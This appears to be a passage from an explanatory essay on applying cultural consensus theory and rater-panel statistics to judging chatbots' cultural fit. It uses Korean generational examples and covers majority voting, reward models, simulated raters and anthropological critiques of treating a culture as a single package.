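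For yes-or-no questions, L is 2, so D_i·D_j = 2M − 1. Two people who agree on 80% of the questions have D_i·D_j = 0.6. If they are equally knowledgeable, each knows √0.6, or about 77%, of the answers. The product would also be 0.6 if one knew all the answers and the other knew 60%.

With a third person, each person's competence can be calculated. Suppose A and B match on 86% of the questions, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. A's competence is √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.5. Larger panels have more pairs than people, so the researchers look for the set of competences that best fits all the pairs.

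The competences then determine how much each person's answer counts. Including lucky guesses, A is right 95% of the time, B 90% and C 75%, which gives odds of 19 to 1, 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. If A says yes while B and C say no, the odds are 27 (9 × 3) to 19 that the answer is no, a probability of 59%. If A and B say yes and C says no, the answer is yes with a probability of 98%.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those based on the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one. It failed on that question because most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and a method based on agreement can't detect a mistake that most people share.

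### Why a few informants can be enough

The method still got 37 of the 40 answers right using only four of the students, two of whom knew little. The researchers calculated that nine informants with a competence of 0.7 are enough to classify at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence.

Agreement between independent, knowledgeable people is strong evidence that their answer is right. Someone with a competence of 0.7 gives the right answer 85% of the time, so each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A 6–3 majority has a lead of three votes, so the odds that it is right are 5.7³, or roughly 180 to 1. At least six of nine such people will be right on about 97% of questions.

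Nine informants are enough to find an answer that everyone supposedly shares, but too few to show whether older and younger people share it. Detecting a 5-point gap between two groups still takes about 285 raters in each, as calculated earlier.

### Testing for a single consensus

To check the assumption of one shared culture, the researchers make a table of the agreement between every pair of informants, corrected for guessing. If competence is the only reason some pairs agree more than others, a single pattern should account for almost the whole table. *Eigenvalues* measure how much of the table each pattern accounts for. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and nobody should have negative competence. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

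Susan Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town include both answers that pass the test and answers that fail it. She asked 24 people which of 27 illnesses were contagious. The first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation in their answers and the second for 8%, and average competence was 0.82. All 24 said that measles was contagious and arthritis was not.

She also asked which illnesses needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a traditional distinction. This time the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values. To check whether the town had two sub-cultures with different beliefs, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 people with positive values separately, but that group also failed the test. The researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

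### When two sub-cultures pass the test

The test can miss sub-cultures that agree about most things. Suppose 70 older and 30 younger Koreans judge a chatbot's answers about family life. Everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own generation's customs, and the two generations agree on three-quarters of the answers. The first eigenvalue is then about four times the second, and nobody has a negative competence, so the panel appears to share one culture.

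The method estimates a competence of 0.78 for the older raters and 0.54 for the younger ones, although both groups know their own customs equally well. It would report the older group's verdict as the Korean one for the quarter of answers on which the generations disagree. With 70 younger and 30 older raters, it would report the younger group's verdict instead. Some anthropologists object to consensus methods because these methods equate culture with widely shared beliefs, which makes people who live differently seem to know less.

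Researchers can look for such divisions by comparing agreement within and between age groups, or by checking whether the second pattern separates older people from younger ones. Newer versions of the theory allow for several sets of right answers. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) extends one of these versions to study public opinion on responsible AI. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a model that finds groups with incompatible beliefs. The model also uses a neural network's representations of items to predict beliefs about items outside the original data.

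### Using the theory with AI

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to survey-based alignment. They gave ten language models questions from the World Values Survey, using six prompts for each of ten countries, and compared the models' answers with people's on 12 subjects. They estimated the shared answers separately for people and models, and measured how strongly the members of each group agreed with one another.

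On corruption and religion, the models' shared answers matched the human ones on 80% to 100% of the questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. The researchers call this *consensus inflation*. On science and technology, the models also agreed more than people did, but they matched the human answers on fewer than half the questions. On happiness, in the five countries with less ethnic diversity, the models agreed much less than people did and matched only 36% of the human answers.

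Pothugunta and Lalor point out that a model's competence here means only how close it is to the majority pattern, not how well it understands a country. The strong agreement between models is also hard to interpret because their answers are not independent. Each model answered with six prompts, and five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

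No one seems to have applied the theory to native speakers' judgements of a chatbot's answers. Romney and colleagues designed it for shared beliefs, not personal preferences, so it would suit questions about knowledge, such as whether most Koreans would recognise a custom, but not questions about whether raters like the custom themselves.

Generous raters would cause another problem, because they often agree by chance. Two people who each accept 90% of answers at random match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The formula then gives D_i·D_j = 0.64, as if both were experts. A version of the theory that uses the covariance between raters' verdicts avoids this, because the covariance is zero for two raters who judge at random.

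### What to report

An evaluation that compares groups should report agreement within each group and between them, separately for each topic. Invented figures for a panel of older and younger Koreans illustrate why. Each figure is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree.

| Topic | Two older raters | Two younger raters | One older, one younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport | 92% | 90% | 91% |
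| Sixtieth birthdays | 82% | 82% | 18% |
| Raising children | 55% | 57% | 55% |

Almost everyone agrees about transport. Older and younger people disagree about birthdays, so a chatbot may need to ask about the family before it gives advice. People also disagree about raising children, but knowing a user's age would not help there. An average over the three topics would hide these differences.

The groups' acceptance rates should also be reported for each topic, since 92% agreement could mean that raters accept nearly every answer or that they reject nearly every one. Alpha is worth adding, as long as readers can see those rates. Publishing the number of raters who gave each verdict on each answer would let others calculate any measure they prefer and would avoid all-or-nothing thresholds like the four-of-five rule in the Indian study.

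Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by drawing raters at random from each group, allowing repeats, drawing answers the same way, and recalculating the agreement. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the results depend on who took part and what they judged. Researchers should keep each person's verdicts together when drawing, because they are not independent of one another.

Many cultural evaluations use panels too small to compare groups of raters. Six raters can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the three older raters and the three younger ones disagree with each other more than the groups in any other split, a permutation test gives a p-value of 10%. With five raters in each group, there are 126 possible splits, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.8%.

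## When one group's judgement is taken as the culture's

Researchers usually report a panel's judgement under the name of a country or language, even when the panel is too small to compare groups. If most of the panel are young graduates, "Koreans accept 80% of the answers" mainly describes young Korean graduates. Researchers start to substitute one group for the whole culture when they choose whom to recruit. The problem grows when they reduce several opinions to one label, and grows again when others use that label to test or train models.

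### Who ends up on the panel

Students and online workers fill many panels because they are easy to reach. Some projects rely on only a few people. For *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions with the help of 15 volunteers from universities and industry laboratories. Two volunteers covered Chinese, and one person covered each of the other 13 languages. A Moroccan covered Arabic. The volunteers for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied the language, and none was a native speaker. The volunteer for Japanese had lived in the language community for one year, and those for Korean and Spanish listed years of study but no residence.

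When a language has only one volunteer, differences between regions or generations cannot show up in the data. The volunteers checked questions written by other people and by language models, accepting 75%, revising 8% and rejecting 17%. But for most languages, the list of volunteers includes no second person who could have questioned a custom.

Some of the questions began as posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The researchers searched it in Chinese for posts about each country, then had GPT-4o translate the 3,518 pages they found into the local language and draft questions from them. A Chinese visitor's post about Japan may be accurate, but it will tend to cover what a visitor notices. This bias matters less here because every question has an objective answer, and a visa rule is the same whoever writes about it. A test of manners built this way would be much less reliable. Lin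 and colleagues acknowledge that grouping people by region misses differences of religion, age, class, gender and education.

Studies also commonly use emigrants in place of people living in the country. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025), people from China, India, Iran and the United States read film plots from their own countries and wrote down the social norms these suggested. A second panel, with 14 members for China, ten for Iran and seven for India, then rated how accurate each norm was. All the members whose residence the paper reports lived in the United States or Canada, though they had to have spent at least five of the past 15 years in the country they represented. Before rating, they answered questions about five pictures, such as a flag and a festival, to bring that country's culture to mind. The researchers acknowledge that living abroad could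 still have influenced the ratings.

Emigrants may remember customs as they were when they left. They also differ from the people who stayed, since moving to North America usually takes money or education. One norm in the study was that killing cows for food is terrible, and four Indian raters scored its accuracy 4, 5, 4 and 2 out of 5. Beef is ordinary food for many people in Kerala and the northeastern states, so a panel from there might have given very different scores. The paper reports the panel members' age, gender, education and residence, but not their home regions or religions.

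Strict rules about who counts as a native can narrow a panel too. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) used two raters per country and required both parents of each rater to be natives living there. This excludes the children of immigrants and of many mixed marriages, who may speak the language natively and follow different customs at home. Raters needed at least a high school diploma, but all ten had university degrees.

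*TALES* (2025) avoided relying on emigrants by recruiting 108 people in India who lived in the region they judged and spoke its language natively. They had to pass several rounds of language interviews, which probably still favoured the well educated.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) judged that a few annotators stood for the norms of a whole group in 16 of the 21 test collections in their table. They chose the collections by hand, so the figure does not estimate how common the problem is in the field.

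### What a majority vote does to a minority of 30%

Suppose 100 Koreans judge 200 of a chatbot's answers about family life. All of them accept 160 of the answers. The same 30 people, most of them older, reject the other 40, which the remaining 70 people accept.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that win a majority vote | 100% |
| Average acceptance rate | 94% |
| Acceptance rate among the 70 | 100% |
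| Acceptance rate among the 30 | 80% |

A developer who sees only the 94% average has no reason to look for a problem. It shows that some people disagreed, but it would be the same if a different 30 people had rejected each of the 40 answers. Everyone would then accept about 94% of the answers, and the chatbot would serve no group worse than another.

Larger panels do not help represent the minority's view, because a majority vote keeps only the majority's opinion, and more raters measure that opinion more precisely. If researchers draw five raters at random, the minority's view wins the vote by chance on about 16% of the disputed answers. With 25 raters, it wins on fewer than 2%, and with 100, on practically none.

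Narrow recruitment makes the loss greater. If people with the minority view make up 30% of the population but only 10% of those recruited, they win fewer than 1% of five-person votes. On 59% of the disputed answers, nobody on the panel would hold the minority view, compared with 17% if recruitment matched the population. Even published vote counts would therefore show no disagreement on most of these answers.

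Six of the datasets in AlKhamissi and colleagues' table treat majority opinion as the correct answer. One of them, Social Chemistry 101, covers American social norms. It includes people's explanations, which show varied reasoning, but models learn from the most common answer. The researchers object that disagreement is a basic part of cultural life and that majority voting treats it as noise.

Some disagreement is noise, such as when one rater has never heard of the university an answer describes. Voting works well when raters are judging a fact that is the same for everyone, but badly when they follow different customs.

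### How a label becomes a training signal

People can use a published label for years without knowing who was on the panel. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such labels can affect training. A *reward model* scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose among its drafts. The paper introduces CARB, a test of whether reward models recognise culturally appropriate answers in ten cultures. Each item has one right answer and three wrong ones.

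The questions about values draw on the World Values Survey to reflect public opinion in each country. Three people checked a sample of 200 items per culture and agreed with one another more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the full collection in place of human annotators. Each item has only one right answer, so a reward model gets no credit for recognising that opinion within a country is divided.

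The team also trained chatbots with 17 different reward models. Reward models with higher CARB scores produced chatbots that did better on other cultural tests, and the scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results. A developer therefore has good reason to choose a reward model with a high CARB score, and the chatbot's answers can then reflect the opinions behind the answer key. However, GPT-4o graded some of the other tests, so the improvement partly reflects GPT-4o's ratings and does not show that native speakers would accept more of the answers.

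Choosing among drafts can remove a minority custom almost completely. Suppose a chatbot recommends a restaurant for a sixtieth birthday in 70% of its drafts and a banquet in 30%, matching Korean opinion. A reward model trained on majority votes scores every restaurant answer above every banquet answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot wrote 16 drafts and a reward model picked the best. With the same method, a user would see the banquet only if all 16 drafts recommended it, a chance of 0.3¹⁶, or about four in a billion.

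Real reward models are less consistent than this. The researchers found that most models' scores depended more on surface features, such as the prompt's language or an explicit mention of a culture, than on the customs in the answer.

Researchers often use human ratings to check an automated judge, which can then score far more answers than people could. The guidelines in Uzor and colleagues' study of Igbo culture list this as the ratings' first purpose, and the annotators judged 20% of the questions. If the raters are few or alike, an automated judge can pass the check by matching their preferences.

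### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Using multilevel models, Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural background affects harm ratings a little on average. They then counted the individual items that only one group of countries would call unsafe, to estimate how much a panel could miss if it left out part of the world.

They divided countries into four quadrants, using the World Values Survey's two scales. One quadrant, for example, contains countries with traditional values and an emphasis on self-expression. A quadrant's ratings of an item counted only if it had at least three raters and they were not all of one gender or one age group. Where possible, the researchers applied the same rule to ethnicity. They then calculated a score in three steps:

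1. Before looking at the ratings, assume that any share of a quadrant's people, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely to find the item unsafe.
2. Use the ratings to calculate H, the probability that more than half of the quadrant's people would find it unsafe.
3. Multiply one quadrant's H by 1 − H for each of the others. The result is the probability that this quadrant alone would find the item unsafe.

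None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant found an angry comment about how slowly the Roman Catholic Church learns offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did. A panel drawn only from the secular, self-expressive quadrant would have passed the comment as harmless. H is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984, for five out of five and 0.5⁹, or 0.002, for none out of eight. Each exponent is one more than the number of raters because of the starting assumption. The score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

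The researchers called an item *culturally sensitive* if exactly one quadrant's score was above 0.5.

| Dataset | Usable items | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 123 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 130 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 174 | 11.1% |
| D3 | 4,453 | 485 | 10.9% |
| Severity | 66 | 2 | 3.0% |

A sixth dataset had only nine usable items, and one of them was sensitive. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced the overall share to about 3%.

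The 10% figure probably includes many chance results. Suppose 30% of people in each of two quadrants find a certain kind of item unsafe, and eight people from each quadrant judge every item. By chance alone, at least five raters in one quadrant and at most three in the other would call the item unsafe on about 9% of these items, which is enough for a score above 0.5. About 4% would still count under the stricter threshold. Such splits are rare on items that nearly everyone finds harmless, so chance may not explain the whole result. Shuffling the raters among the quadrants and repeating the count would show how much of the result is due to chance.

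The definition of "unsafe" was also broad. In most of the datasets where raters used a scale, any score above "completely safe" counted as unsafe. The researchers chose this rule to avoid missing harmful items, and they describe the result as a rough estimate.

All Koreans are in the same quadrant, as are all Danes, so the count does not measure what a panel of young Koreans would miss about older ones. But researchers could apply the same calculation to age groups or regions. If all five older Koreans on a panel rejected an answer and none of the eight younger ones did, the score would again be 0.98.

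### Models in place of missing raters

Recruiting raters from every group is expensive, so developers may want to use a language model to simulate the missing groups. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict if most people in a quadrant would find an item unsafe. They trained two small models on human ratings and instructed two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant. They compared the models with a baseline that labelled every item unsafe.

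All four models beat this rule on two datasets but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three with ratings from all four quadrants. They did about as well as the rule or worse for two of the quadrants. Stronger models might do better, but the researchers saw no clear improvement from the smaller trained model to one about nine times its size.

The trained models were more useful for finding items that need a wider panel. The researchers gave them equal numbers of sensitive items and items that every quadrant considered safe. The better model scored 0.72 on F1, which balances finding sensitive items against raising false alarms, while calling every item sensitive would score 0.67. A model that found 75% of the sensitive items and wrongly flagged 33% of the safe ones would also score about 0.72. If only 10% of items were sensitive, that model would flag about 37 in every 100, of which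 seven or eight would be sensitive. This would save the raters some time but miss a quarter of the items they most needed to see.

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, examined automated judges in 12 countries. Five people in each country read 31 short scenarios and rated the AI's behaviour in each as bad, partly bad or not bad. In one, a user attributes an illness to *usog*, a Filipino folk belief, and raters decide whether the AI has encouraged the belief by helping to keep a record of visits and symptoms. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions about how to judge such behaviour. The researchers conclude that a judge with one universal standard may miss what matters to users in different places.

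With so few raters, countries could also disagree by chance. Each country's answer to a question comes from about 14 ratings by the same five people. If opinion in every country were split 60–40 in the same direction, and all the ratings were independent, the majority answer would match in all 12 countries only about 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written a justification for each possible answer, which may have steered raters towards the answer with the most persuasive justification.

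The team then compared four models' judgements with those of the human majorities and chose Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, partly because of its low cost. Gemini matched the majority 67.7% of the time. All four models did best in countries where the raters agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Ayad and colleagues suggest that some of the models' apparent errors may reflect differences of opinion within a country. When a panel splits three to two, a model gets no credit in this comparison for agreeing with the two raters in the minority.

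Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 out of 10 for political bias when the scenarios named no country, but averaged 2.7 across the 12 countries when they did. Scenarios without a country tended to concern American conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West raised religious and colonial issues. This is good evidence that a test designed for one country can give the wrong impression of a model elsewhere, but weaker evidence about automated judges, because the scenarios changed as well.

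Models that play members of a group also tend to make them too alike. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models details such as the age, education and occupation of 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, then had the models answer 55 of the survey's questions as each person. For 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. If the model had copied the answers of a random member of the same group, the figure would have been about 50%.

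When the model has only a few personal details, guessing close to the group's typical answer often predicts a person's answer best. But a panel of such guesses would hide most of the disagreement within each group and could make a small gap between groups look like a clear division. Replacing the list of details with a conversation reduced the effect, and GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues studied survey answers, so models asked to accept or reject a chatbot's advice might behave differently.

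Liu and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o, which predicted that nearly all Iranians would strongly agree that people discourage young bachelors from living alone. The Iranian raters were divided. GPT-4o also predicted that Chinese people would disagree that working all the time is bad, but the Chinese raters moderately agreed. Even a small panel of emigrants can reveal differences that a simulated panel would miss.

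### What the remedies cost

Quotas address the problem during recruitment by reserving places on the panel for each group. Saakyan and colleagues recommend setting them for cultural background as well as for age, gender and ethnicity. Quotas are difficult to set for combinations of these characteristics. Five regions, five age ranges and two genders make 50 combinations, almost as many as the 63 participants in the Danish study. Researchers can set a separate quota for each characteristic instead, but they might then recruit enough older people and enough people from Jutland but no older people from Jutland. A quota for older people can also be filled by people who aren't typical of their age, such as 80-year-olds who do paid tasks online.

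Post-stratification corrects an unbalanced panel after the ratings are collected, by weighting each group to match its share of the population. Suppose a panel has 80 younger and 20 older raters, while the population is split evenly between the two groups. If the younger raters accept 30% of the answers and the older ones 70%, the plain average is 38%, and giving each age group half the weight raises it to 50%. The weighted result depends heavily on the 20 older raters, so its statistical precision falls to about that of a balanced panel of 64. With 95 younger and five older raters, each older rater would count as much as 19 younger ones, and the panel would be about as precise as a balanced panel of 19.

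Weighting makes an average more representative, but the average still doesn't show whether the groups disagree. Weighting also can't make up for a group that has no raters.

Separate scores would reveal the minority's lower acceptance rate in the earlier example, which was 80% when everyone else's was 100%. But each group would then need enough raters, which can mean hundreds of people, as calculated earlier. Developers might promise to keep every group's score above a certain level. If the groups are small, however, the lowest score will be partly due to chance, and a developer could spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

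Publishing the number of votes for and against each answer takes little effort, and others can train a judge to predict the vote shares instead of a single label. The counts are informative only if the panel is large. A 3–2 vote to accept an answer gives little indication of how divided people are, because five raters produce it about 31% of the time when the population is evenly divided and about 20% of the time when four in five people accept the answer.

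In a discussion, members of a culture can explain what a vote leaves out. The discussions in the five African communities took up to 114 hours of the participants' time in total. AlKhamissi and colleagues favour this kind of work and want communities to help decide which disagreements matter. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) likewise urges researchers to work with the people a technology affects and to be open about their own position. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) raises the concern that annotators seldom share in the benefits of what they help to build, and long discussions require even more work from them.

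Discussions can also silence people. A Korean grandson may not want to contradict his grandmother in front of others, so his apparent agreement may be politeness. Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting private judgements before and after the discussion and publishing both. They could also have each generation meet separately before bringing everyone together.

All these remedies except discussion require participants' personal details or work much better with them, and in small groups those details can identify someone. Only three participants in the Danish study had grown up in North Jutland. Someone who knew that a neighbour had taken part might recognise the neighbour's questions and comments from region, age range and gender alone. Researchers can withhold results for groups below a minimum size or merge them with others, but this hides the small groups again. One compromise is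 controlled access, in which outside researchers could request calculations on the full data and receive only totals.

### Who may speak for a culture

Some scholars object to the idea of a single cultural judgement, however carefully researchers recruit participants. *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures* (Narayan, 2004; first published 2000) criticises treating cultures as packages with sharp edges and fixed contents, developing an argument from *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998). Narayan argues that people draw the boundaries between cultures, often for political reasons, and that members of one culture may differ sharply in their values while sharing many with outsiders. For example, an Indian feminist may agree more with a Western feminist than with a conservative Indian.

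Her concept of *selective labelling* describes how powerful members of a society can present the changes they like as consistent with tradition and those they dislike as a betrayal of it. She cites Olayinka Koso-Thomas's research in Sierra Leone, where people had given up nearly all the initiation rites that once came before female circumcision, because they no longer had the time or money, but still regarded the cutting as essential to preserving tradition. A panel of people who approved of the practice might likewise reject a chatbot's criticism of it as foreign to their culture, and a report of their acceptance rate would present one side of a local dispute as the local view.

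In *Theses on Method*, the historian of religions Bruce Lincoln warns scholars against mistaking the dominant part of a group, such as one sex, age group, class or caste, for the culture itself. AlKhamissi and colleagues view an annotator's choices as reflecting that person's own relationship with a tradition, shaped by circumstances including the terms of the annotation work.

Even if nobody can speak for a culture, it may still make sense to ask whether a chatbot suits it. In *Rethinking Culture*, Patten (2011) accepts that members of a culture do not all share a set of beliefs or values that outsiders lack. He argues instead that the same conditions formed them, such as common institutions and a common process of socialisation. On this account, people can belong to one culture and disagree about almost anything, because the same upbringing can lead to different opinions.

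Patten was defending the rights of minority cultures, but his account also suits the Korean example. The grandmother and her grandson may both belong to Korean culture even though they disagree about the banquet, but this does not mean that either can answer for the other. A farming county in the 1960s and Seoul in the 2010s shaped people in very different ways, so it is debatable how much of their upbringing the grandmother and grandson share. Patten's argument makes it reasonable to talk about Korean culture, but it does not support deciding what that culture contains by majority vote.

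### The case for a single answer

Many customs are so widely shared that a small panel is enough to judge them. If 95% of people would accept an answer, a majority of five random raters will accept it 99.9% of the time, compared with 84% of the time if 70% of people would. Money spent on hundreds of raters to confirm which side of the road Danes drive on would be better spent on a larger panel for questions about birthdays or raising children. Even AlKhamissi and colleagues, who object to treating countries as cultures, accept that nationality can remain a useful category alongside others. Laws and school systems, for example, are often national.

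A chatbot also has to answer users who reveal nothing about their family. If 70% of Koreans prefer the restaurant and 30% the banquet, recommending the restaurant to everyone suits 70% of users. Recommending each custom as often as people prefer it suits only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), though it sounds fairer. The majority custom is therefore a sensible default if the chatbot can give only one answer.

An AI can usually do better than default to the majority's custom, by mentioning both customs or asking what the family normally does. That makes the answer longer or requires another message from the user, which is worthwhile for a question about a birthday party but irritating for one about bus tickets. Even when the majority opinion is a reasonable default, it can be a bad answer key, because a benchmark that accepts only the restaurant could mark the more helpful reply as wrong. In the Indian study,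 an automated judge took marks off for true additions of this kind.

Dividing people into groups also risks stereotyping them. A developer who knows that older Koreans prefer banquets may have the chatbot recommend one to anyone who seems old. This works for 90% of users if nine in ten older people want a banquet and nine in ten younger people don't, but if the split is only 55–45 in each direction, it gives 45% of users the wrong custom because of their age. Saakyan and colleagues warn that data on cultural differences can encourage such generalisations about individuals. Narayan's objection to the package picture would then apply to "older Koreans" as much as to "Koreans".
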